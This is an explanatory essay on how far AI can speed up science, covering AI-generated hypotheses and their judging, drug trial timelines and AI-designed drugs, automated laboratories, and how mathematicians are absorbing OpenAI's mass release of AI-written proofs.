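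The written explanation may not match the proof the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen arguing that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean proof can still be correct, but anyone studying the written version would be learning from a different argument.

### Hypotheses that only experiments can test

Outside mathematics, scientists often have to judge an idea long before anyone can test it. Bao, Wu and colleagues studied such judgements in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). They extracted the puzzle and background, but not the hypotheses, from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 language models to propose new hypotheses from this material. Preprint authors then each rated five of the AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and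 their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

The authors did not rate their own hypotheses alongside the AI ones, so the ratings can't show whose ideas were better. The team could still compare what people and models had proposed. In only 0.8% of papers, the human authors predicted that an effect would be absent, and every model made such predictions far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted an absent effect, none of the models did. These omissions matter because a well-chosen negative prediction can show where a theory stops working. The shortage of published negative results is one likely reason the models make so few of these predictions.

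Ordinary chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses, whereas models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses about as diverse as the human authors'. At least one weakness in AI's ideas therefore seems to shrink as models improve.

AI models were poor judges of the hypotheses. Their ratings did not correlate with the scientists' by more than 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scientists marked weak ideas harshly, but the models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated AI-generated ideas more highly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own. The judges the team named date from 2025, and newer ones may be better, but using judges like these for training would teach a model to produce ideas that other models rate highly.

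Bao and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn scientists' taste directly. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, and trained a small model to give each hypothesis a score, r, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the scientist prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the scientists' choices as well as possible. The trained model beat leading AI judges by up to 27%, and its predictions matched a scientist's preferences more closely than reviewers' judgments typically match one another.

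Scientific taste therefore seems to be partly learnable. But the scores predict which ideas scientists like rather than which are true. The scientists in the study preferred safe ideas: a rise in a hypothesis's probability rating increased their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as an equal rise in its novelty rating. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. A model trained to match their preferences would probably suggest competent, familiar projects and might miss the most important ones.

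Opinions are popular as feedback because they are quick to collect. The scientists in the study spent an average of 15 minutes each on their ratings, or about 1,300 hours in total. Testing all the hypotheses would take about 2,100 years of work if each one took a single researcher a month.

Co-Scientist's suggestions for liver scarring faced a more demanding test, because they were tested in cells. Co-Scientist chose three of the five drugs, and Gary Peltz chose the other two. Both of the drugs that worked were Co-Scientist's, but three drugs picked at random from the five would include both 30% of the time. The experiment supports using AI to pick candidates for a known problem. Because Peltz set the goal and chose the test, it does not show that AI can choose the problem.

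### Whole pieces of professional work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on complete projects with loosely defined standards, all of which clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often people judge the AI's result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

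If progress followed a logistic curve through those two scores, agents would reach 95% around the end of 2027. That date depends heavily on one AI model's score. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21%, and a curve through that score would reach 95% about a year later. Two scores are also far too few to show that progress follows a logistic curve.

Even so, a rise this steep suggests that AI can improve at work a computer can't mark. People have to judge these projects, and a client's brief leaves many choices to the worker. But the worker knows from the brief what the client wants, and can learn from the client within days whether the work is good enough. A scientist choosing a research programme has no such brief and can't find out that quickly whether the choice was a good one.

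### Will research judgement improve with scale?

Optimists can argue that choosing good questions is a skill like any other, and that larger models with more training will learn it. Reasoning already makes AI hypotheses more varied, a small model can learn some of scientists' taste, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Developers could also train models on past research, where much of the feedback has already arrived. For example, they could show a model the ideas that biologists had in 2015 and reward it for predicting which ones had worked by 2025.

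Sceptics reply that this record leaves out most failures, and that scientists never learn what would have come of the projects they rejected. They argue that judgement has to come from trying ideas and seeing what happens, which takes years in much of science. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about how far AI will go, but the sceptics expect progress to slow beyond what can be definitely tested. Williams, too, raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

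People learn judgement from very little feedback, so slow feedback can't be the whole explanation. A biomedical researcher who worked on one six-year project at a time would see about seven results in a 40-year career. Researchers also learn from supervisors, colleagues and other people's mistakes. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can learn as much from a few examples as people do, or needs the thousands of scored attempts that mathematics and programming provide.

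If the optimists are right, by 2030 we should see agents choosing their own questions in theoretical physics and machine learning, and specialists considering some of the answers important. Laboratories would often let agents decide which experiment to run next. If the sceptics are right, agents in 2030 will do almost any calculation or proof that people can specify, but scientists will still choose most of the questions. The novelty bottleneck that Liang describes would then limit how much AI can speed up exploratory work, however cheap the AI becomes.

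Both sides expect AI to do very well on precisely stated mathematics, so further famous proofs will not settle the argument. Machine learning should provide evidence sooner than biology, because many of its experiments finish within hours or days. If AI's judgement improves in machine learning but not in biology, slow feedback is probably the obstacle. If it improves in both at about the same time, the optimists' case becomes much stronger. In METR's tests in November 2026, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that AI still lacked good judgement even in machine learning.

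The most direct test would give scientists and agents the same budget and let each group choose which hypotheses to test. If 20% of the scientists' hypotheses and 30% of the agents' held up, researchers would need to test about 290 hypotheses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a field where each test takes months, such a trial would have to begin soon to produce results by 2030.

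## Experiments, clinical trials and other physical limits

AI has made ideas much easier to produce but only slightly easier to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, concludes that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines. It starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances when people make conjectures and try to refute them. AI agents now supply plenty of conjectures, but refuting one usually takes equipment, materials and permission.

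AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, writes many candidate algorithms, scores them, and builds the next generation from the best. It can run unattended as long as a computer does the scoring. A chemist can also use it to search for a catalyst, but someone still has to make the highest-scoring candidates and measure how well they work.

Suppose a laboratory can test 50 candidates a year and 2% of candidates work, so it finds one that works each year on average. If an AI agent expands the list of candidates from 200 to 2,000 and the laboratory picks from the list at random, it still finds one a year. If the agent also ranks the candidates well enough that 6% of those tested work, the laboratory finds three a year, even though its experiments are no faster.

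Laboratories rarely check whether high-ranked candidates succeed more often than low-ranked ones. A reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests a cheap way to check, which is to include two or three low-ranked candidates in every round of tests and compare their success rate with that of the high-ranked ones. With so few low-ranked candidates per round, the comparison would need many rounds.

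### From hypothesis to approved drug

Biologists usually begin a drug project by choosing a target, often a protein whose activity they want to change. Chemists look for a molecule that has that effect, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. A drug company then tests it in people.

| Stage | Purpose | Average length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | About 70% |
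| Phase 2 | First signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Benefit and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 years | 25 to 30% |
| Review | A regulator decides whether to approve the drug | 1.3 years | Not given |

The lengths come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and describe drugs from 2011 to 2020. The other figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

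The four stages add up to 10.5 years. Epoch AI cites eight years as typical for trials and approval. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 7.9 years for one group of drugs made from living cells. The studies cover different drugs, and some report averages, which a few very slow projects can raise.

Patients spend only part of this time taking the drug. The FDA says phase 1 lasts several months and phase 2 lasts two years at most, much less than the averages in the table. IQVIA (2026), a company that helps run clinical trials, blames the long timelines on slow enrolment and the gaps between trials, as well as the length of the trials.

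Most drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Epoch AI cites failure rates of about 50% in each of the three phases, so about 12.5% of candidates pass all three. The FDA's figures imply that only 6 to 7% do. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a combined success rate of 10.8% for 2023, the highest since 2018.

Animal tests, which are supposed to remove bad candidates earlier, are a poor guide, and running the same tests faster would not make them more reliable. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials. Among 83 drug treatments that reached human trials, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in the animals, and another four succeeded with caveats.

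These durations largely determine which drugs regulators can approve by 2030. A drug that takes eight years and wins approval in December 2030 must have entered trials around December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. One that takes 10.5 years must have entered trials in mid-2020. The startups' drugs took a median of 4.2 years from the start of phase 3 to approval, so even a drug that started phase 3 in late 2026 would only just be approved by the end of 2030. Nearly all the drugs approved by 2030 will therefore have already been in trials in 2026.

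AI can save more time before the trials begin. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported taking a drug for lung scarring from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of at least five to six years. If that stage normally takes 5.5 years and the trials and review take 10.5, the whole path would shorten from 16 years to 12, an acceleration factor of 1.3, and eliminating the early stage entirely would raise the factor only to 1.5.

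The research behind a drug can begin long before the company's project. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee and colleagues, 2017) found a median of 29 years between the start of a line of research and its first clinical trials. Epoch AI points out that faster early research could shorten this timeline. Even so, a target that AI helps discover in 2027 will hardly ever lead to an approved drug before the mid-2030s.

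### Choosing better candidates

Drug companies can also gain by taking better candidates into trials. The chance of getting through all three phases is the product of the chances for each phase:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If each of the three phases has a 50% success rate, a candidate has a 12.5% chance of passing them all. Raising each rate to 60% increases that chance to 21.6%, so the same number of candidates yields 73% more successful drugs, though each drug still takes as long to develop. The table shows how many trials companies would need to run, on average, for each success.

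| Success rates in phases 1, 2 and 3 | Candidates that succeed | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 21.6% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50%, 40%, 50% | 10% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 90%, 40%, 50% | 18% | 5.6 | 5 | 2 |

The last two rows are closer to what AI seems to have achieved so far. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that nearly 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with 40 to 65% historically, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which is the historical average. Improving only the phase 1 success rate means fewer phase 1 trials for each successful drug, but just as many of the larger phase 2 and phase 3 trials.

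Even the phase 1 advantage may not be due to AI. Critics point out that most of these projects work on well-understood biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The sample was also small. Of the 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015, 67 were still in them in 2023, so few can have finished phase 2. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of small companies' AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, and calls the benefit tantalising. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) warns that the advantage may not last into later phases, and notes that a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

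A company could also use AI to predict which trials will fail, and not run them. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that predicts approval with a score of 0.78 to 0.81, meaning that it ranks a drug that won approval above one that did not about four times out of five. But its most useful inputs included the results of earlier trials and the sponsor's record, and a company choosing what to take into phase 1 has no trial results yet. Another model, PrOCTOR, predicts toxicity from a drug's chemistry and target, and scores 0.83. It could help with safety, the main question in phase 1, but phase 2 needs better predictions of whether a drug will work.

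### AI-designed drugs in trials

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI listed three candidates in phase 3 or beyond.

| Drug and company | Condition | What AI contributed | Stage in November 2026 | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations to choose among compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
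| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Optimising an antibody | Two phase 3 trials | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Lung scarring with no known cause | The target and the molecule | Phase 3 | October 2029 |

Zasocitinib has by far the best evidence. In two large trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. AJMC (2026) reports that more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit to week 60. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an existing pill for the same target, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

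It is much less clear that AI deserves the credit. Nimbus Therapeutics found the compound in 2020 by assessing more than 13,000 candidates against an already known target. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug would probably not count in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about drug sales, which requires AI methods that were unavailable before 2023.

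Rentosertib is a better test of what generative AI can do, because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial split its patients between several small groups, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

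Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in its phase 3 trial, which it called the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI. Generate Biomedicines had reportedly treated its first phase 3 patient in January, so whether Insilico's trial was first depends on how much AI must contribute for a drug to count as AI-driven.

The new trial is due to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, or roughly seven per centre, and treat each of them for a year. The main results are expected 37 months after the first dose. Apart from the last patient's year of treatment, that leaves about two years for finding patients and analysing the data. AI might shorten those two years, but measuring the effect of a year's treatment still takes a year. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes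 well. If the review took the average 1.3 years after the main results, approval would come in early 2031.

### How far trials can be shortened

The Covid-19 vaccines show that clinical trials can go much faster than usual. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found that products approved in Europe over a ten-year period spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development. The fastest vaccines took eight months, 11 times faster than the median. The slowest product, an antibiotic, took 18.6 years, partly because the company had to change its manufacturing process several times.

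Most of the usual 7.3 years was therefore not biologically necessary for a vaccine of this kind. But the conditions were exceptional, because governments and companies gave the vaccines overriding priority, and infections were so common that researchers could quickly see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Neither condition holds for a rare, slowly progressing lung disease.

Ordinary policy changes save less time. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs with accelerated approval finish about three years sooner, and drugs that regulators designate as breakthroughs finish about 1.3 years sooner.

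Industry-wide figures show no AI speedup yet. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. But a speedup would be slow to appear in these figures, because drugs that completed development in 2025 had typically started around 2015. It would appear sooner in the time companies take to enrol patients in new trials.

### How an automated laboratory works

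Earlier in the process, companies hope that robots will run the experiments. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in automated laboratories. A typical one works in a loop:

1. Scientists set a goal that an instrument can measure, such as the yield of a reaction, and limit the materials and conditions allowed.
2. A model chooses a batch of experiments, including some that it expects to do well and some that will teach it most.
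3. Software turns the batch into instructions for robots, which measure out the ingredients, mix them and heat or incubate them.
4. Instruments measure the results and send the data to the model.
5. The model uses the data to choose the next batch, while people restock materials and repair whatever breaks.

The total time for a project is roughly:

T = R × (w + h)

Here R is the number of rounds, w is the waiting time in each round while cells grow or reactions finish, and h is the time for everything else in the round. Robots and models mainly reduce h. Running more experiments at once can reduce R, but it does not change w.

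In a hypothetical project, cells grow for five days each round, and people need nine more days to prepare, measure, analyse and plan. Ten rounds of ten experiments take 140 days. If automation cuts the nine days to one, ten rounds take 60 days. If the laboratory also runs 100 experiments per round and learns enough to finish in five rounds, the project takes 30 days. The project is then 4.7 times as fast, while the laboratory completes 23 times as many experiments per day, and either number could accurately be reported as the improvement.

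The published gains also mix higher throughput with faster steps. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a system that uses images to choose bacterial colonies and isolates 2,000 of them an hour, more than 20 times as many as people can. This is a gain in throughput, since the bacteria grow no faster. An automated materials platform reportedly cut the time needed to fuse powders by heating from between two and six hours to 10 minutes, making that step 12 to 36 times as fast, because the process itself changed.

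Reorganising a laboratory can matter as much as automating it. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can get experimental data within 24 hours of an AI-led drug design. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman attributes the speedup to these changes, not to AI. This seems mostly right, although a model that can design the next drug within an hour is more useful to a laboratory that can return data in a day than to a slower one.

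Robots are best suited to experiments that use standard containers, repeat the same few movements and give quick results. Some chemistry fits this description, but work with animals does not. Many disease models give useful results only after the animals have aged. Hall adds that robots handling real materials raise safety problems that software does not.

Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, James Zou, the Stanford data scientist, told Hall. Their cost per experiment depends on how busy they are. A facility that costs $1 million a year to own and run works out at $20 per experiment if it does 50,000 a year, but $500 if it does 2,000. Shared facilities can therefore make sense for universities. Google DeepMind recommends that governments build some and let outside scientists book time, as US national laboratories already do with large instruments. Britain has an £81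 million centre of this kind for materials research, the Materials Innovation Factory.

### Will simulation replace experiments?

The most optimistic forecasts assume that AI will remove the need for many experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman replies that AI improves almost none of the steps that set the pace of research. Scientists wait 12 to 18 months for a grant and many months to breed mice with the right genes, and recruiting patients can take years. In Blekhman's example, reading and generating hypotheses take only 5% of a project, so by Amdahl's law, speeding them up would save little time.

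The 5% figure is only illustrative. Desk work as a whole took up a far larger share of the projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues studied, although much of it was waiting that AI alone would not shorten.

Simulation is most likely to replace an experiment when scientists have checked it on similar cases and its errors are smaller than the difference they want to detect. To develop the drug zasocitinib, Nimbus used computers to assess more than 13,000 compounds, which saved chemists from making most of them. But Takeda then needed results from nearly 3,000 patients, because no simulation could reliably predict how well the chosen compound would clear people's skin or what side effects it would have.

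Epoch AI similarly considers laboratory experiments almost certain to remain an important part of biologists' daily work. It is unsure only how many experiments better predictions will make unnecessary. The reduction could be very large for experiments that screen many alternatives, but it will probably be small for final tests, which are meant to catch the models' errors.

Medical progress could increase tenfold without every trial running ten times as fast, because companies could run more trials at once. But they would need many more patients, doctors and hospitals, or far better drug candidates. Even perfect selection of candidates would raise the success rate only eightfold, from 12.5% to 100%. And few drugs that AI designed at the start of a five-year period would finish their trials by the end of it. Amodei's prediction is therefore more plausible for knowledge about cells and proteins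 than for approved treatments.

### Telescopes, reactors and field seasons

Other sciences depend on equipment that laboratories cannot easily duplicate. A large telescope has a limited number of clear, dark hours each year. If astronomers already request four times the available hours, and AI lets them write three times as many good proposals, the share of proposals that get time falls from a quarter to a twelfth. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time at facilities and expects the competition to get worse.

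The rate at which radiation damage accumulates limits research on reactor materials. To learn how a metal will behave after ten years of radiation, engineers can expose it to a stronger source, but they then have to show that rapid damage resembles slow damage. Ecologists have even less control over timing. If they study a species that breeds each spring, they have four more breeding seasons before the end of 2030, however quickly an AI agent analyses the results.

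More sites or instruments would raise throughput in all these fields. An ecologist with sensors in 100 forests instead of ten can compare more conditions in the same spring. Agents could also plan observations better and search old data, so scientists use scarce time only on questions that can't be answered from existing data. Neither approach would shorten a study of how a forest recovers over ten years.

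Google DeepMind wants public research bodies to rent out bench space and instrument time to people testing computational predictions. It has set up a biology laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with its agents. The company sells these agents, so it benefits if governments pay for the testing. But its argument also implies that buying more agents without adding laboratories would achieve little in the experimental sciences.

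## How research communities absorb large volumes of AI-generated results

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory to test a proof, so AI has brought them to a different limit sooner than other scientists. People still have to find out what a new result means, whether it is right and what they can do with it. Absorption, as this work is called here, usually has five steps:

1. Screening: deciding which results deserve a closer look.
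2. Checking: finding out whether they are correct.
3. Understanding: learning why a result is true, well enough to explain it to others.
4. Choosing: picking out the results that matter to the field.
5. Building: using the ideas in new research, teaching or technology.

The steps overlap, since specialists often judge whether a result matters before they check every line. A result can also stay at one step for years. In 2013, the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to fix problems in the argument, which grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a computer had verified the proof by November 2026.

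### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 open problems and produced solutions or progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

Reading the manuscripts takes far more effort than producing them did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate costs $100 to $1,000. If two specialists each spent two weeks on every manuscript, the reading would take about 60 years of full-time work in total. At Anthropic's assumed $95 an hour for a researcher, it would cost about $15,000 per manuscript. The two weeks are a guess, but the paper on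 the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has 199 pages.

In the first few days, mathematicians mostly divided the work by looking for problems they already knew. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected short responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One contributor, Roman Sauer, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Others reran the computer-checkable proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This informal system quickly finds readers for solutions to famous problems, but solutions to obscure ones probably go unread for longer.

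OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired another 14 papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

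Errors do more damage when papers depend on one another. For example, the release includes a solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would have about an 86% chance of being right.

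The number of failed attempts matters too. If the model had written a convincing but false proof for only 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, there would be about 36 false results, a tenth of the number OpenAI published. Nothing suggests the real number is that high, but a reader can't estimate it from the successes alone. Computer-checkable proofs are therefore particularly useful when results come from thousands of attempts.

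### What a formal proof settles

Counts of how many papers came with such proofs differ. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results did, Leech and colleagues report that 42% had complete certificates, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the papers had some Lean code. Incomplete proofs probably explain some of the difference. By Xena's count, roughly 400 manuscripts had no Lean code.

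Once Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, barring a bug in Lean. Readers don't have to trust the model or follow the argument, but they still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted.

Xena, a blog about formal mathematics, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's standard type for natural numbers includes zero, so a version that doesn't require a, b and c to be positive is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a well-formed statement, but it won't accept any proof of it.

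A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is harder to notice. If the assumptions accidentally contradict each other, the theorem applies to nothing, and Lean would accept a correct proof that may be only one line long.

A formal statement is simple to check if it uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts have examined. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines to state formally. But one formalisation of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, needs over 10,000 lines of new code just to state the problem, and someone has to read those lines before a proof can establish much.

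The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes proves a different result from the paper. Xena counts 290 theorems from OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper by OpenAI's model addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title could easily think the main result had been checked.

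People also have to run the code themselves. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in its core checker, so important results are worth verifying with several independent checkers.

On 12 November, more than five weeks after OpenAI's release, Xena reported that nobody had yet done these tests systematically, though there was no reason to expect any to fail. The tests were delayed because too few people were doing the work, even though each test is much quicker than reading the proof.

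For OpenAI's December result about four-dimensional spheres, Lean accepted a proof that one "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the six accompanying papers go further, with results such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. The accepted proof does not cover those broader results.

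### Checking gets faster

AI is also making it much easier to write formal proofs. In May 2026, Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. By September, Anthropic's agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the result was sound. In November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours.

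The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Human checkers had therefore missed many small errors but apparently none that invalidated the theorem.

Authors can now do some of the checking before they publish. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. If this becomes normal, reviewers can spend less time looking for mistakes and more time judging whether a paper is worth reading.

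Some experts want mathematicians to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a coordinated effort but think a rushed one would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. For example, if ten groups of agents each write their own definition of the same object, anyone writing a later proof has to choose one or show that they agree. A shared library takes longer to write, but people have to check each definition only once.

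### Who will understand the proofs?

Mathematicians usually expect people who publish a proof to understand it, explain it in talks and answer questions about it. When an AI agent finds a proof overnight, there may be nobody who can do this. Nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them for advice. AGMAI is independent of AI companies, and its members are unpaid.

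A week before the release, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, AGMAI wants that person to publish and explain it in the usual way. If nobody does, it wants the company to help mathematicians understand the paper. OpenAI said it had used this advice, but it followed only part of it.

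| AGMAI's advice for proofs nobody yet understands | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computation |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Provided some Lean code for around 45% of papers, and promised more |
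| Report how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Said the model had attempted about 4,000 |
| Help fund human understanding, with independent non-profits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI also asked companies to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and to rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. AI can do much of this, and doing it once before release saves every reader from having to do it. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI went ahead before releasing the model, although it said it was working on a responsible release.

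Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the publication "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all of them would find many uses for those ideas, some practical. He adds that people might leave the understanding to AI too.

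Forecasts of mathematical progress depend on whether people have to understand each result before anyone can build on it. If they do, mathematics will advance roughly as fast as people can read and understand proofs. If agents can use one another's proofs directly, it could go much faster, but mathematicians would then have a growing body of reliable theorems that few of them could explain, and would probably find it harder to decide which questions to ask next. Some agents already use one another's proofs, since four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the quasi-Riemann result.

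Universities currently give people little reason to do this reading. They have mostly rewarded being first to prove a theorem, not spending a year making an AI-generated proof readable. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss the problem. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for such explanations in hiring and promotion, and place less value on the first proof when AI can produce it easily. It also suggests that departments consider accepting job applications without research plans, presumably because those plans might be obsolete within months.

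The new work falls on the same people who already teach and review papers, and the Harvard group expects its changes to increase their workload for a while. There may also be fewer people who can read hard proofs in the future. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to suffer most. Students have traditionally learned to understand hard proofs partly by proving smaller results. If AI proves those first, departments will have to train students another way.

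### Why delays grow near capacity

Reviewing can seem to be coping well until a small increase in submissions produces long delays. Imagine a review office that can handle 100 papers a month on average. Papers arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. The standard formula for the average time from submission to decision in such a queue is:

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of papers the office can review in a month, and λ is the number that arrive. With 90 arrivals, T is 1/10 of a month, or about three days. Five more arrivals would halve the spare capacity and double the time to about six days.

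| Papers arriving each month | Average time to a decision | Average number of papers in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| 105 | Keeps rising | Grows by about 5 a month |

The delays come from uneven arrivals. In a quiet week reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for a busy week. When arrivals are close to capacity, reviewers have too few quiet weeks to catch up. Above 100 arrivals a month, they never catch up at their normal rate.

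Real journals have many reviewers working at once, and they take far longer than three days because each reviewer keeps a paper for weeks. These differences change the times in the table, but the times still rise steeply as submissions approach the limit. Authors also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. If 30% of all submissions come back for another round, 63 new papers a month become 90 submissions, and 70 become 100, which is enough to fill the system.

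A sudden release has an even larger effect. If the office normally receives 90 papers a month and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts arrive as well, it can review only 10 of the manuscripts a month and needs about six years to clear them. If it normally receives 95 papers, it needs about 12 years. These figures for one office are hypothetical, but they show why mathematicians could need years to make sense of the release, as the headline of Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) puts it. This is true even though 722 papers is a small number compared with a year's output in mathematics.

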